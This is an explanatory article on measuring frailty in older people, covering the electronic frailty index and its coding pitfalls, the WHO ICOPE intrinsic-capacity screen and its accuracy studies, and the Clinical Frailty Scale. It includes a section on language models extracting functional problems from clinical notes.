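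A clinician has to confirm frailty before it goes into the record as a diagnosis. NHS England says the eFI can find groups of people who are likely to be frail, but cannot do this for specific individuals. Some practices skipped the confirmation by batch-coding, which meant using software to convert eFI results into diagnostic codes for a whole list of patients at once. NHS England's *GMS Contract requirements for the identification and management of people with frailty* (2017) advised against this because patients with a wrong diagnosis might get unsuitable treatment or have their future care planned around a frailty they did not have.

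Batch-coding is the wrong rule, does harm even when the software has counted every deficit correctly, and is tedious to undo. NHS England told practices they could either delete all the codes in bulk and start again, or review every patient coded as severely frail and remove the mistakes one at a time. Until a practice does one of these, the label can reach other services through the shared summary of the patient's record. Patients can increasingly read it too. In *Using the new electronic frailty index (eFI2) to aid frailty identification*, Nimmons, Clegg and Walters (2025) write that people dislike being called frail and may lose the motivation to look after themselves, and they urge caution in adding the diagnosis.

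Clinical confirmation removes false alarms, but it does not find the people the index missed, because the clinician starts from the list of patients the index flagged. A missed patient depends on somebody noticing the problem at an ordinary appointment.

ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *IMPACT SNAPSHOT* reports that in the first year practices assessed over 2.5 million older people and identified about 1 million with moderate or severe frailty. That is about 40% of those assessed, whereas NHS England expected about 15% of all people over 65. Practices may have begun with patients they already thought were frail, or the index may have flagged too many people, and the totals alone don't show which. The summary also reports 210,687 medication reviews and 25,570 referrals to falls services, and estimates that the referrals prevented 2,300 falls, about one for every 11 referrals.

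Confirming frailty in person takes far more time than searching records, but some areas have done it on a large scale. In Mid and South Essex, more than 20,000 additional people received a practitioner-validated Clinical Frailty Scale score in under two years, according to HTN's *NHSE publishes best practice guide for frailty pathways with emphasis on data* (2026), a trade-press account of new national guidance.

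### Two missing codes

Suppose a woman of 82 has ten of the 36 deficits: high blood pressure, arthritis, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, poor hearing, urinary incontinence, falls, polypharmacy, difficulty getting out of a chair, and trouble with everyday activities. Her index should be 10/36, or 0.28, which is moderate frailty. Her doctor knows about the last two problems but has never entered a code for either. The software therefore counts only eight deficits and scores her 8/36, or 0.22, which is mild frailty. If the practice offers medication reviews only from moderate frailty upwards, the software will not suggest one for her, although she takes at least five medicines and has been falling.

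Leaving the two missing items out of the calculation would give her an index of 8/34, or 0.235, still just under the cut-off. The software also cannot detect that the items are missing, because a record without a code for mobility problems looks the same whether the patient walks well or has a problem that nobody coded.

The two codes in the example describe function, which doctors seldom code. A practice needs a code for diabetes to organise blood tests and prescriptions, whereas trouble with shopping tends to end up in the free text of a note, if the patient mentions it at all. Function also has little weight in the eFI. Only four of the 36 deficits (activity limitation, mobility and transfer problems, being housebound, and needing care) directly describe what a person can do, compared with 14 of the 40 in the index that Searle and colleagues built from interviews.

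People who rarely see a doctor have more than two codes missing from their records. A deficit is recorded only if the patient has contact with the health service and somebody notices and codes the problem. A man who has stayed away for twenty years may have an eFI of zero, the same as a man whose doctor examined him last week and found nothing wrong.

Coding also differs between practices. NHS England explains that a practice that has run projects on older people's care may have coded more deficits and will then appear to have more severely frail patients. A practice whose electronic records go back further and have stayed on one software system will also appear to have more. This affects planning as well as individual care. HTN describes a dashboard in South West London that uses the eFI and a hospital score to map frail patients across the region, and such a map may partly reflect differences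 in how thoroughly practices code.

Old codes cause the opposite error. *The dynamics of frailty development and progression in older adults*, a study of English records from 2006 to 2017, counted a deficit as present if its code appeared "at any point" in the patient's history. If a man has seven current deficits, plus codes for dizzy spells in 2003 and a stomach ulcer that healed in 1996, his index is 9/36, or 0.25. The software suggests a review for him but not for the woman with ten real deficits. A patient who recovers also keeps the deficit for life, so the index can rise over the years but hardly ever fall. A study that uses it to follow people over time will therefore find very little recovery from frailty.

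### What a missing code could mean

*The dynamics of frailty development and progression in older adults* states that the eFI has "no missing data", because the software searches the complete record. *Measuring frailty* (2025), which compares the eFI with an index built from survey interviews, gives the scoring rule as 1 for present and 0 for "absent if not recorded". Missing entries therefore never prevent the calculation, which is convenient for a practice with thousands of patients. But a zero can mean either that a clinician looked for the problem and did not find it, or that nobody looked.

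A more cautious design would set the diagnosis items to missing for anyone with no codes in the past two years. The man who stays away from the doctor would then have no score instead of a perfect one, and the practice could telephone him. This rule would not help the woman in the example, because her record has plenty of recent codes and lacks only the two that matter.

Withholding scores when data are missing also has a drawback. *Reconstruction of a Risk Analysis Tool That Uses Nursing Data* (2025) rebuilt an 11-item frailty score from the records of two Florida hospitals and left out every patient with a missing item. Of the 60,475 inpatients in the original data, 10,863 remained, although some of the others were excluded because they were under 65. The excluded patients included those whose residence was recorded as "homeless" or "unable to assess". A hospital that applied the same rule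 would have no frailty score for some of the people most likely to need help after discharge.

The Florida study also suggests how much an index loses without information about function. When the researchers removed one item at a time from their model of deaths in hospital, removing shortness of breath made the largest difference, and removing everyday function came a close second. Nurses on those wards routinely record patients' eating, grooming, toileting and walking, but general practices have no equivalent routine.

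### What eFI2 changed

The successor to the eFI is a statistical model that predicts whether, within a year, a person will start to receive a home care package, go into hospital after a fall or fracture, move into a care home, or die. Best, Shuweihdi and colleagues built the model from the records of 78,760 people in Bradford and tested it on 660,417 people in Wales, all aged 65 or over (*Development and external validation of the electronic frailty index 2*, 2025).

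eFI2 also has 36 factors, but they are a different 36, chosen from 79 candidates, and they include alcohol and difficulty managing medicines. Each has a weight that depends on how strongly it predicts the outcome. The British Geriatrics Society's *Electronic Frailty Index 2 (eFI2)* (2026) adds that codes for problems that can resolve, such as depression and many symptoms, now expire after a time limit. The man with the dizzy spell in 2003 should no longer get a higher score because of it.

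eFI2 is modestly more accurate than the original index. In Wales its c-statistic was 0.723, compared with 0.687 for the original. In Bradford, where the researchers built the model, eFI2 scored 0.803. The drop of 0.08 between Bradford and Wales is more than twice its improvement over the original. Its calibration slope in Wales was 1.104, which means that its predicted risks were slightly too close to the average.

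eFI2 does much less to correct for missing codes. Nimmons and colleagues, one of whom led the development of both versions, acknowledge that both depend on what is in the record. A time limit can also create a gap, because a persistent symptom may drop out of the score if nobody codes it again. Since time limits mostly correct scores that are too high, underestimates may make up most of the error that remains in eFI2.

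Software that receives the score from another system can misclassify patients if it doesn't account for the change of version. For eFI2, mild frailty starts at 0.09, moderate at 0.16 and severe at 0.24. A patient with an eFI2 of 0.20 is moderately frail, but a program that still uses the old cut-offs will classify the same patient as mildly frail and may suggest nothing. Both versions are in use. ARC Yorkshire and Humber reports that eFI2 is available to 60% of England's general practitioners and that another large software system is adding it. A recommendation can't safely be based on a record that stores the score without its version.

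Archer, Relton and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of the electronic frailty index+ (eFI+) tool*, set out to build four models to help services choose which older people to offer specific interventions. The model for new home care packages uses 80 predictors and has a c-statistic of 0.81, though the team could not complete its external validation. It was trained on who received a new package in the past. Someone who needed help at home but never got it therefore counts as not needing it, and a service that follows the model may keep missing similar people.

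### Predicting death and recognising frailty

The original eFI predicts bad outcomes well for such a simple sum. The developers tested it on more than 700,000 patients whose records they had not used to build it. The table gives first-year rates of death and nursing-home admission relative to fit patients, adjusted for age and sex, and the unadjusted number of emergency admissions.

| Category | Death | Nursing-home admission | Emergency admissions per 1,000 people per year |
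|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Mild frailty | 1.9 | 1.9 | 211 |
| Moderate frailty | 3.1 | 3.2 | 407 |
| Severe frailty | 4.5 | 4.8 | 707 |

The c-statistic for death within a year was 0.72 in one set of records and 0.76 in the other. For unplanned hospital admission it was 0.66 and 0.71.

Differences of this size between groups are useful for planning services but are a weak basis for decisions about one patient. Stow and colleagues (2018) compared people aged 75 and over who had died with people of the same age and sex who had not. Three months before death, 76% of those who died had a score above 0.19, meaning seven or more deficits, but so did nearly half of the survivors (a specificity of 53%). In a group where 5% of people die within three months, only about 8% of those above this cut-off would die in that time.

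None of these studies checked whether patients with high scores were frail. Brack, Kynn and colleagues (2023), in *Validated frailty measures using electronic primary care records*, limited their systematic review to studies that did, by comparing a record-based measure with an in-person assessment. A score that predicts death can still misclassify frailty. A man of 70 with nine well-controlled conditions may have a raised risk of death and still play tennis twice a week, but the eFI would class him as frail. Prediction studies can also miss the effect of poor coding, because a uniform error barely changes the ranking of patients. If every practice left two deficits uncoded for each patient, the c-statistic would hardly change, but everyone with nine or ten deficits would drop from moderate to mild frailty and no longer qualify for a review.

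There is less evidence that the index agrees with an assessor's judgement. *Validation of an electronic frailty index with electronic health records* (Orfila, Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues, 2022) compared a Catalan version with the Clinical Frailty Scale and found an area under the curve (equivalent to the c-statistic) of 0.821. This is good agreement, but it too measures how well the index ranks patients and does not show that the categories are right. NHS England considers the eFI relatively sensitive but not very specific, so it tends to flag too many people. Nimmons and colleagues cite clinicians who found that it overestimated frailty in some patients and underestimated it in others, which a mixture of old and missing codes would produce.

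Two North American versions show how easily a validation study can make an index look better than it is. *Development and testing of an electronic frailty index* (Thandi, Gibb and colleagues, 2025) adapted the British list to records in British Columbia and tested whether scores rose with the number of visits, polypharmacy and cognitive impairment. But more codes can be entered at every visit, so people who visit often would tend to have higher scores even if they were no frailer. Polypharmacy and memory problems are also both deficits in the British index. *Gerontologizing the Learning Health System* (Callahan, 2025) reports that the index at Wake Forest University in North Carolina has 54 deficits and a c-statistic of 0.79 for death. That figure includes the contribution of age, sex, ethnicity and past use of care, so it is a poor guide to how much the frailty score adds. Wake Forest also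 counts anyone above 0.21 as frail, a level that the English eFI calls mild frailty.

### Filling the gaps from free-text notes

If doctors describe a patient's function in their notes without coding it, software could look for it there. Language models can do this without a list of every possible phrase for trouble with stairs. An American hospital team tried this with 616 patients over 51. Their version of the eFI used 35 diagnosis codes from outpatient visits in the previous two years and counted anyone who scored above 0.2 as frail. The team then used two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to find functional problems in the notes of physiotherapists and case managers. They added these problems to the score, which they still calculated with a fixed rule rather than a language model.

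With codes alone, 91 patients (14.8%) were classed as frail. Adding the problems that GPT-4 found in the notes raised the number to 247 (40.1%), an increase of 156 patients, or a quarter of the total. Adding the problems that GPT-3.5 found in the same notes instead raised it to 323 (52.4%), 76 more than with GPT-4.

It is much less clear that the new scores were more accurate. The team looked at who died, returned to hospital or went into an institution within 90 days of discharge. After adjustment, the odds ratio linking frailty with at least one of these events was 1.13 for the codes alone, 1.15 with GPT-4 and 1.16 with GPT-3.5, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. The event rates reported for frail and non-frail patients are inconsistent with the team's own totals. With codes alone, for example, the rates are 17.8% and 11.5%, but 51.9% of all patients had an event.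 The team did not compare the new labels with a clinician's assessment, so the 156 extra patients may include both frail people whom the codes had missed and people wrongly labelled frail.

Two features of the design would raise the count even if the models had read every note correctly. The team kept the cut-off at 0.2 after adding a source of deficits, which raises nearly everyone's score. The notes were also written during the hospital stay, when a patient with pneumonia may need help to reach the bathroom, even if they walk normally a month later. The codes covered the two years before admission, so the combined score mixed patients' usual health with their health in hospital.

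Both models are several generations old. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports that "even the best LLMs make extraction errors". The project used language models to turn a large collection of hospital discharge summaries into structured data, partly so that researchers could check code-based frailty measures against what clinicians wrote about function. It also faced a practical obstacle, because clinical notes are too sensitive to send to outside companies and there were too many records to run the models on local machines.

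Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*, did use a local model. It estimated a standard score of everyday function item by item, because therapists write about function much more often than they formally assess it. Researchers can check these estimates against the formal scores, whereas the American study had no such scores to check against. Routine use is still rare. Hriti, Dabravolskaj and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Frailty Identification in Older Adults*, found 24 studies that used artificial intelligence to identify frailty. Fourteen used logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and only two reported using their models in clinical settings.

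Extraction can help the 82-year-old woman, whose doctor knows about her mobility and may well have written it down. If the practice finds the note, it can add the code, which raises her index to 0.28 for every later use. The man who has not seen a doctor for twenty years has no recent notes for a language model to read, so the practice can learn how he is only by asking or examining him.

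## The World Health Organization's intrinsic-capacity screen

ICOPE begins with a short screen of intrinsic capacity, which a nurse, a trained volunteer or the older person can carry out. Unlike the eFI, ICOPE does not depend on medical records. WHO's *Integrated care for older people (ICOPE)* (2024), the second edition of its handbook for primary care, sets out four steps: a basic assessment, an in-depth assessment, a personal care plan, and follow-up.

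### From Step 1 to a care plan

Step 1 takes 8 to 12 minutes. It has six domains rather than five because it treats sight and hearing separately.

| Domain | Question or test | Result that leads to Step 2 | Help available straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Remember three words; give the date and place | Any word forgotten, or date or place wrong | Cognitive stimulation, exercise |
| Locomotion | Rise from a chair five times without using the arms | More than 14 seconds, or unable to try | Exercise programme |
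| Vitality | Lost more than 3 kg in three months? Lost appetite? | Yes to either | Balanced diet with high-protein foods |
| Vision | Check of the outer eye; distance and near charts | Visible abnormality, worse than 6/12 in either eye, or poor near sight even with reading glasses | Reading glasses, blood-pressure check |
| Hearing | Whispered words, tones, or digits in noise | Failed test | Advice on communication |
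| Psychological | Felt down, or had little interest in things, in the past two weeks? | Yes to either | Stress management, relaxation |

For cognition, vision and hearing, the assessor first asks whether the person has a problem, and anyone who says yes goes straight to Step 2 without a test. Anyone with diabetes or high blood pressure also goes to Step 2 for vision, however well they see. Of the 464 older Koreans in *Diagnostic accuracy of the WHO ICOPE step 1 screening tool* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026), 57% had high blood pressure, so this rule alone would send more than half of them for a fuller eye assessment.

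Someone who cannot attempt the chair rises fails the test, which avoids the blanks that frail people leave in many other scores.

If a man needs 17 seconds for the chair rises but passes everything else, a community health worker can start him on an exercise programme and refer him to primary care. A nurse or doctor then confirms the problem with a fuller test, such as the Short Physical Performance Battery, which combines balance, walking speed and chair rises into a score from 0 to 12. The nurse or doctor also looks for underlying diseases, reviews his medicines and asks about his home. His care plan starts from his own goals and might include strength training, a walking stick and changes to the house, and he has to agree to each of these. The handbook has similar pathways for the other domains, and further ones for social care, carers and urinary incontinence.

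### Apps and a chatbot

Toulouse University Hospital has run a digital version of ICOPE since 2020 and enrolled 10,903 people in under two years. Older people can complete Step 1 alone, with a relative or with a professional, through an app and website called ICOPE Monitor. There is also a chatbot, ICOPE Bot, which dates from 2020, before language-model chatbots were in general use. The plan was for people to repeat Step 1 every four to six months, with a professional stepping in for those who could not manage it alone, according to *The World Health Organization (WHO) Integrated Care for Older People (ICOPE) Framework*, a review of ICOPE's adoption worldwide.

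ICOPE Monitor raises its alerts by fixed rules, one domain at a time. After an alert, a health professional asks how the person did the test, to make sure the data are right, according to Berbon, Abellan Van Kan and colleagues (2025) in *Identification of pre-frail/frail older adults using the Integrated Care for Older People*. If the data are right, a nurse uses a decision algorithm to judge how far the problem affects daily life, finds out whether anyone is already dealing with it, and asks whether the person wants to continue. Step 2 goes ahead only after these checks. The *ICOPE Passeport* leaflet advises people who screen themselves to see their GP about any abnormal result.

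WHO has a different app for health workers, which takes them through the pathway and prints a summary with a care plan. According to WHO's *Ageing and Health* page, the app is based on the first edition of the handbook, from 2019. *Sensitivity and Specificity of Three Measures of Intrinsic Capacity in Older People* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a pass mark of 6/18 for distance vision, taken from that edition, whereas the second edition requires 6/12 in each eye. A woman whose sight is between these two marks would pass under the old rule but need an in-depth assessment under the new one. As with the eFI, a stored result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

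Self-screening also changes the tests. The whispered-word hearing test needs a second person, so the French app asks people who are alone whether they have noticed hearing loss. A phone usually displays the date, which makes the orientation question easier. *Reliability of Self-Screening for Intrinsic Capacity Impairments Using the ICOPE Monitor App* compares self-screening with a professional's screening of the same person on the same day. This is a good test of whether people can use the app unaided, but even perfect agreement would not show that the results are accurate, because both screenings use the same short items.

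InnoScot Health's *Digital tool supporting earlier identification of frailty 'before crisis occurs'* reported in December 2026 that Age Well Check, another self-assessment tool, could enter an NHS pilot as early as 2027. People can use it to assess their frailty on their own or with a clinician.

### How accurate Step 1 is

To measure the screen's accuracy, researchers give everyone both steps and use Step 2 as the reference assessment. Lu, Li and colleagues did this with 228 people aged 75 and over in a residential community in Beijing (*Diagnostic performance analysis of the Integrated Care for Older People (ICOPE) screening*, 2023). Step 1 flagged 158 of the 167 people who had at least one impaired domain, a sensitivity of 94.6%. It cleared 38 of the 61 who had none, a specificity of 62.3%.

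The results for single domains were much more uneven. Step 1 flagged cognition in 53.9% of people, nearly always because they forgot one of the three words, but only 17.1% were impaired on the reference test. The chair test underestimated locomotion problems, flagging 50.0% of people compared with 60.1% for the fuller battery. The researchers used the same questions about sight and hearing in both steps, so the results for those two domains matched perfectly by design, which raises the overall sensitivity.

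The overall figure also counts an impaired person as detected when Step 1 flags the wrong domain. The chair test missed 29 people with a locomotion problem, but only 9 impaired people passed the whole screen, so at least 20 of the 29 were flagged for something else. Step 2 is meant to confirm problems in the domains that failed. If a woman with a mobility problem is flagged only for memory, she gets a fuller memory test, and her mobility problem goes undetected unless the nurse notices how she walks.

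A flag is more likely to be correct when the problem is common. Leung, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic capacity of older people in the community*, screened 304 people aged 60 and over in Hong Kong. The two vitality questions flagged 55 of them, but the reference assessment found a nutrition problem in only 8 of those 55, a positive predictive value of 15%. Nobody else had a nutrition problem, so sensitivity was 100%, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on eight people.

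For the screen as a whole, Step 1 flagged 192 of the 202 people with any impairment and 39 of the 92 without one. The positive predictive value was therefore 192/231, or 83%. More than two-thirds of this sample were impaired. With the same sensitivity (95%) and specificity (57.6%) in a population where 30% are impaired, it would be

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.424) = 0.285 ÷ 0.582 = about 49%

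A flag that was right five times out of six in Hong Kong would be right only half the time. The study's table lists 262 people flagged for mood but only 231 flagged for anything, so at least one of those rows is wrong. The example above uses the overall row as printed.

The next table compares five studies, including one not yet described. In *Implementation and validation of the WHO ICOPE framework in Andorra*, Heras, Missé and colleagues (2025) gave both steps to 857 people across the country. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

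| Sample | Any domain | Cognition | Locomotion | Vitality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 228 people aged 75+ | 95 / 62 | 100 / 56 | 79 / 93 | 51 / 95 |
| Hong Kong, 304 people aged 60+ | 95 / 58 | 75 / 92 | 85 / 93 | 100 / 84 |
| Jinju, Korea, 464 people aged 65+ | 89 / 45 (four domains) | 73 / 50 | 70 / 84 | 59 / 70 |
| Andorra, 857 people aged 60+ | – | 69 / 59 | 65 / 93 | 49 / 94 |
| Nursing homes in Ningbo, China, 475 people aged 80+ | 96 / 92 | 85 / 93 | 98 / 96 | 85 / 96 |

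The lowest sensitivities come from a healthier group. Rojano i Luque, Blancafort-Alias and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of decreased intrinsic capacity*, tested 207 independent people in Catalonia aged 70 and over without dementia. Step 1 caught 89% of cognitive impairment, but only nine people had cognitive impairment. In the other domains it caught between 44% and 57% of problems. Most of the mobility problems were mild, and a quick test easily misses people whose results are just past the cut-off.

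In Ningbo, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found at least one impairment in 91.8% of the nursing home residents, so the specificity of 92% is based on only 39 people. Many residents were probably also so far past the cut-offs that any reasonable test would have flagged them. Even there, the hearing question missed 39% of those who failed a digits-in-noise test. Ma and colleagues suspect that older people overestimate their hearing, and that a quiet nursing home makes few demands on it. They suggest that Step 1 could replace Step 2 outside the sensory domains to save resources. The Catalan and Korean results are a strong argument against doing so for people who live at home.

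Some of the published accuracy comes from overlap between the two steps. The Short Physical Performance Battery includes the same five chair rises as Step 1, so anyone who is slow at them loses points on both. When Chang and colleagues removed the chair rises from the reference, the area under the curve for locomotion fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The three-word recall and the mood questions also come from longer scales that often serve as the reference.

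Changing the reference standard can also make a screen look better. In Andorra, the sensitivity of the two yes-or-no mood questions rose from 41% to 71% after "local adaptations". The questions stayed the same, but the team changed how it scored the reference questionnaire, by counting how often each symptom occurred. For vision, the team changed the screening question itself. The original Step 1 question covered any problem with sight, and most people who said yes already had glasses that corrected it. Limiting the question to uncorrected problems raised specificity from 17% to 99.5% but lowered sensitivity from 83% to 50%. Of the approximately 42 impaired people in the sample, the revised question missed about 21, compared with 7 before.

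### Whether the items work alike for everyone

An item is fair across two groups if people with the same capacity are equally likely to fail it. The three-word test probably does not meet this standard. Among Koreans without cognitive impairment, it wrongly flagged 54% of those with no more than elementary schooling and 42% of those with more education. Among those with impairment, it correctly flagged 76% of the less educated group and 54% of the more educated group. Flagging more people in one group, whether or not they are impaired, in effect applies a stricter cut-off to that group. The test similarly had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in women than in men.

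Education cannot fully explain the false alarms. In Beijing, 98.7% of participants had at least a high-school education, yet the cognition items wrongly flagged 44% of unimpaired people. Chang and colleagues cite a study in Toledo, Spain, in which only 18% of healthy older adults recalled all three words.

The reference assessment can also be unfair to people with little schooling. In Hong Kong, Step 1 missed 19 people who scored below 22 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test. Eleven were illiterate and seven had only primary schooling. All 19 lost points on the test's visual and executive tasks, which include drawing. Some may have been cognitively well but unused to such tasks, in which case Step 1 passed them correctly. The Korean study reduced this problem by using a reference assessment with separate cut-offs by age and education.

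The screen's accuracy also differed between rural and urban Koreans. The chair test detected 86% of locomotion problems in rural participants but only 53% in urban ones, and the gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and education. The rural participants had worse physical function on average, so their impairments may have been easier to detect. For cognition, both sensitivity and specificity were lower in rural participants, so a different cut-off could not improve both.

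Evidence on language is weaker, because a comparison between Hong Kong and Andorra also reflects differences in age, schooling and reference tests, but there is a clear risk that language affects results. WHO's free hearing app plays spoken digits in six languages, and someone who takes the test in a second language may fail it despite hearing well. The three words in the memory test are only examples, and a translator may pick harder ones.

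### Adding the domains into one score

ICOPE gives a pass or fail for each domain, and neither Step 1 nor Step 2 has a standard total score. Researchers and software developers often want a single score, so they create their own.

The simplest scoring method is a sum. Lu and colleagues give one point for each of nine problems in Step 1, so 9 is the worst score. *Heterogeneous trajectories of intrinsic capacity and their predictors*, a study of Chinese nursing homes, also adds up nine yes-or-no items, but on its scale a higher score means better capacity. Software that read a score of 8 from Lu and colleagues on the nursing-home scale would classify a very impaired person as healthy. A sum also gives more weight to domains with more questions. For example, low mood and loss of interest count as two problems, while being unable to get out of a chair counts as one.

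To average tests with different units, researchers usually convert each result into the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the sample's average, and then take the mean. A person's score therefore depends on who else was in the study. Suppose a woman takes 14 seconds for the chair rises. In a survey with an average of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 4, her score is half a standard deviation worse than average. In a survey of frailer people, with an average of 16 seconds and the same standard deviation, the same time is half a standard deviation better than average.

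A factor model estimates the weights from the data. It assumes that one underlying capacity affects all the tests:

Test result = loading × capacity + error

A test's loading is how strongly it reflects the shared capacity. The model estimates loadings from the correlations between tests, so tests that correlate strongly with the others get more weight. This is less arbitrary than counting questions, but if another study replaces the walking test with grip strength, or leaves out hearing, the loadings change and the model measures a slightly different "capacity". Lu and colleagues cite studies from mainland China and Hong Kong whose models support the five-domain structure. That supports grouping the tests this way, but does not make a score of 0.6 in one study equal to 0.6 in the other. To make the scores comparable, researchers would need to give both sets of tests to the same people, or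 include enough identical items in both and check that those items work the same way in each study.

Ma and colleagues show how much the choice of tests affects results in the same residents. Their third tool was a score proposed by López-Ortiz in 2022, which rates five domains from 0 to 2 for a total of 0 to 10. Using its depression scale, they identified depression in 30.5% of residents, compared with 44.4% using the different scale in their Step 2. The score also relies on self-reported sight and hearing, and with it they identified sensory problems in 49.5% of residents rather than 81.7%.

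A high total score can also hide an impairment that needs attention. On the López-Ortiz score, 31.6% of the residents had "high and stable" capacity (9 or 10 points), but only 13.3% had no impaired domain. At least 18% of residents therefore had a high total despite an impairment. A rule that offered help only to people scoring below 9 would exclude them, even if every test result was correct.

The importance of each domain also varies by place. In *A decade of difference*, Sampaio (2026) compared 4,825 people in Brazil with 25,978 in Europe. Hearing impairment was associated with difficulty running a household in Brazil, while poor vision was significantly associated with that difficulty only in Europe. The two surveys may have measured some domains differently, which could explain part of the contrast. Still, weights that predict disability well in Europe may predict it poorly in Brazil.

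### The case for the screen, and for not stopping there

The best argument for Step 1 is that it is cheap and that Step 2 corrects its false alarms. A trained volunteer can do it with a chair, a watch and an eye chart. Suppose a district screens 1,000 people, of whom 300 are impaired, and Step 1 performs as it did in Hong Kong. It would flag 285 of the impaired people and 297 of the others. The district would then need 582 Step 2 assessments rather than 1,000, and would miss only 15 impaired people. The 297 people with false alarms would each lose part of an afternoon, but both steps together took about an hour in Andorra, so avoiding 418 assessments would save a lot of time.

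The argument is weaker where most people are impaired. In the Korean sample, Step 1 flagged 83% of participants. Only 79 people passed and would have skipped the in-depth assessment, and 42 of them had an impairment. A service for a similar group might as well give everyone Step 2.

Where nurses are scarce, a service can also use the alerts to decide whom to see first. Berbon and colleagues found that 84.7% of people with a mobility alert alone were pre-frail or frail on Fried's criteria, as were 88.9% with a nutrition alert alone. These figures are probably higher than among all app users, because the study included only people who had gone on to Step 2. The alerts also measure much the same things as two of Fried's criteria, weight loss and slow walking, either of which was enough to count as pre-frail. Ranking people by their alerts may still be useful for deciding who waits.

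WHO expanded Step 1 in the second edition of its handbook partly for places where Step 2 is unavailable or people may not attend it. Software could therefore give advice based on Step 1 alone and still broadly follow the handbook. The Beijing results show what would happen if a fixed rule sent advice for every flagged domain and reported "no problem found" for the rest.

| Domain | People given advice | Of these, without a problem | People told "no problem" who had one |
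|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 123 | 84 | 0 |
| Locomotion | 114 | 6 | 29 |
| Vitality | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| Psychological | 80 | 53 | 10 |

Whether the unnecessary advice does harm depends on what it is. Gentle exercise, company at meals and regular sleep suit nearly everyone, and WHO recommends giving such advice whatever the result. Other advice depends on facts that the six domains do not cover. For example, the handbook recommends 6 to 8 cups of fluid a day unless a doctor has set a limit, so software giving this advice has to ask about limits first.

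Telling someone that they may have a memory problem is different, because 84 of the 123 people who got that message would have no impairment and no way to find that out without Step 2. WHO says it is unethical to screen people for high blood pressure if they cannot get a referral and treatment. Arguably, at least the same standard should apply to a memory screen whose positive results are wrong about two times out of three. A language model that wrote the advice from the same flags would repeat these errors, and it might state "possible" memory loss as fact.

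False reassurance is harder to correct because, as with the eFI, only people who were flagged get follow-up checks. Rojano i Luque and colleagues suggest repeating the screen about every six months for people who pass. That would catch problems that develop or worsen between screenings, but a woman who has been underweight for years, with a steady weight and a normal appetite, will pass the vitality questions every time. Adding body mass index to those questions raised their sensitivity from 51% to 69% in Beijing and from 59% to 68% in Korea, with little loss of specificity. An app can calculate body mass index from height and weight.

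## The Clinical Frailty Scale: from bedside judgement to scoring by language models

The electronic frailty index and the ICOPE screen build their results from separate items, while the Clinical Frailty Scale relies on a single overall judgement. A rater finds out how the person lives, compares this with nine short descriptions, and picks the one that fits best. The rating can reflect things that diagnosis codes miss, but it depends on the rater. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do the rating instead.

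### How a rater reaches a level

The levels run from very fit, fit and managing well (1 to 3), through very mild, mild, moderate, severe and very severe frailty (4 to 8), to terminally ill (9). The rater talks to the patient, and to a relative if possible, about how active the patient is and what help they need. The choice between levels 5, 6 and 7 depends almost entirely on how much help the patient needs. At level 5 they need help with tasks such as shopping or finances, at level 6 also with housekeeping and often bathing, and at level 7 with all personal care. In people with dementia, the level generally follows the severity of the dementia, with mild dementia corresponding to level 5.

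The rating should describe the person's usual health, not their condition on the day. In *Association of Frailty with Adverse Outcomes in Patients with Suspected COVID-19 Infection*, staff rated patients as they had been two weeks before they came to the emergency department. A woman with pneumonia may be unable to wash or stand and so appear to be at level 7, even though she was doing her own shopping two weeks earlier and belonged at level 3. The lower level is a better guide to her reserve. Software that receives only the number 7 cannot determine whether the rater was describing usual health or condition on the day.

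For less experienced raters, the classification tree replaces the overall judgement with a series of questions. The rater asks first about basic activities such as dressing, then about household tasks. If the person manages all of these alone, the rater asks about their illnesses, how they rate their own health, and how active they are. The same answers always lead to the same level, but a single answer can decide the result. A man who has never cooked because his wife always did may answer that he needs help with meals, which puts him at level 5. An experienced rater would ask whether he could cook if he had to.

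### How often raters agree

*Translation and validation of the Thai clinical frailty scale and classification tree* (2025) reports the best recent figure for agreement between raters. A geriatrician and a research nurse independently rated 53 hospital inpatients, and kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the Chinese version of the scale. The tree and the ordinary scale agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.94 in all 213 participants, but this mostly shows that the tree reproduces the scale's definitions, since both use the same facts about the patient.

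The patients in the Thai study were easier to rate than those on many wards. The study excluded people with dementia, altered consciousness or severe hearing loss, and nobody was at level 8 or 9. The paper's methods section also lists a different statistic for the comparison between raters, the intraclass correlation, which counts near misses as partial agreement. If 0.80 is an intraclass correlation, it does not show how often the two raters chose exactly the same level.

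The researchers compared the scale with a 30-item frailty index in 61 inpatients. They reported that moving the cut-off from level 4 to level 5 raised specificity from 55.0% to 79.3% and sensitivity from 92.7% to 93.5%. But a stricter cut-off cannot flag more people, so sensitivity cannot rise unless the reference for frailty changes. A sensitivity of 93.5% equals 29 out of 31, and a short frailty questionnaire classed 31 participants as frail, so the level 5 figures probably use that questionnaire as their reference. A software developer who relied on these figures would choose level 5 and believe that the change did not reduce sensitivity.

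Agreement is lower when the rater never meets the patient. In *Agreement between Clinical Frailty Scale-scores based on information from patient interviews*, a medical student used medical records to rate 145 patients on two Swedish geriatric wards, without knowing the ratings staff had made from interviews. The two ratings were identical for 102 patients (70%), with a kappa of 0.66.

This kappa is weighted, so it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the quadratic weights that the Swedish researchers used, a difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one, and a difference of three counts nine times as much. That is reasonable for a general measure of agreement. But a treatment rule with a cut-off at level 5 separates patients at levels 4 and 5 just as it separates patients at levels 1 and 8. A one-level disagreement can therefore reverse the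 recommendation, yet weighted kappa penalises it least.

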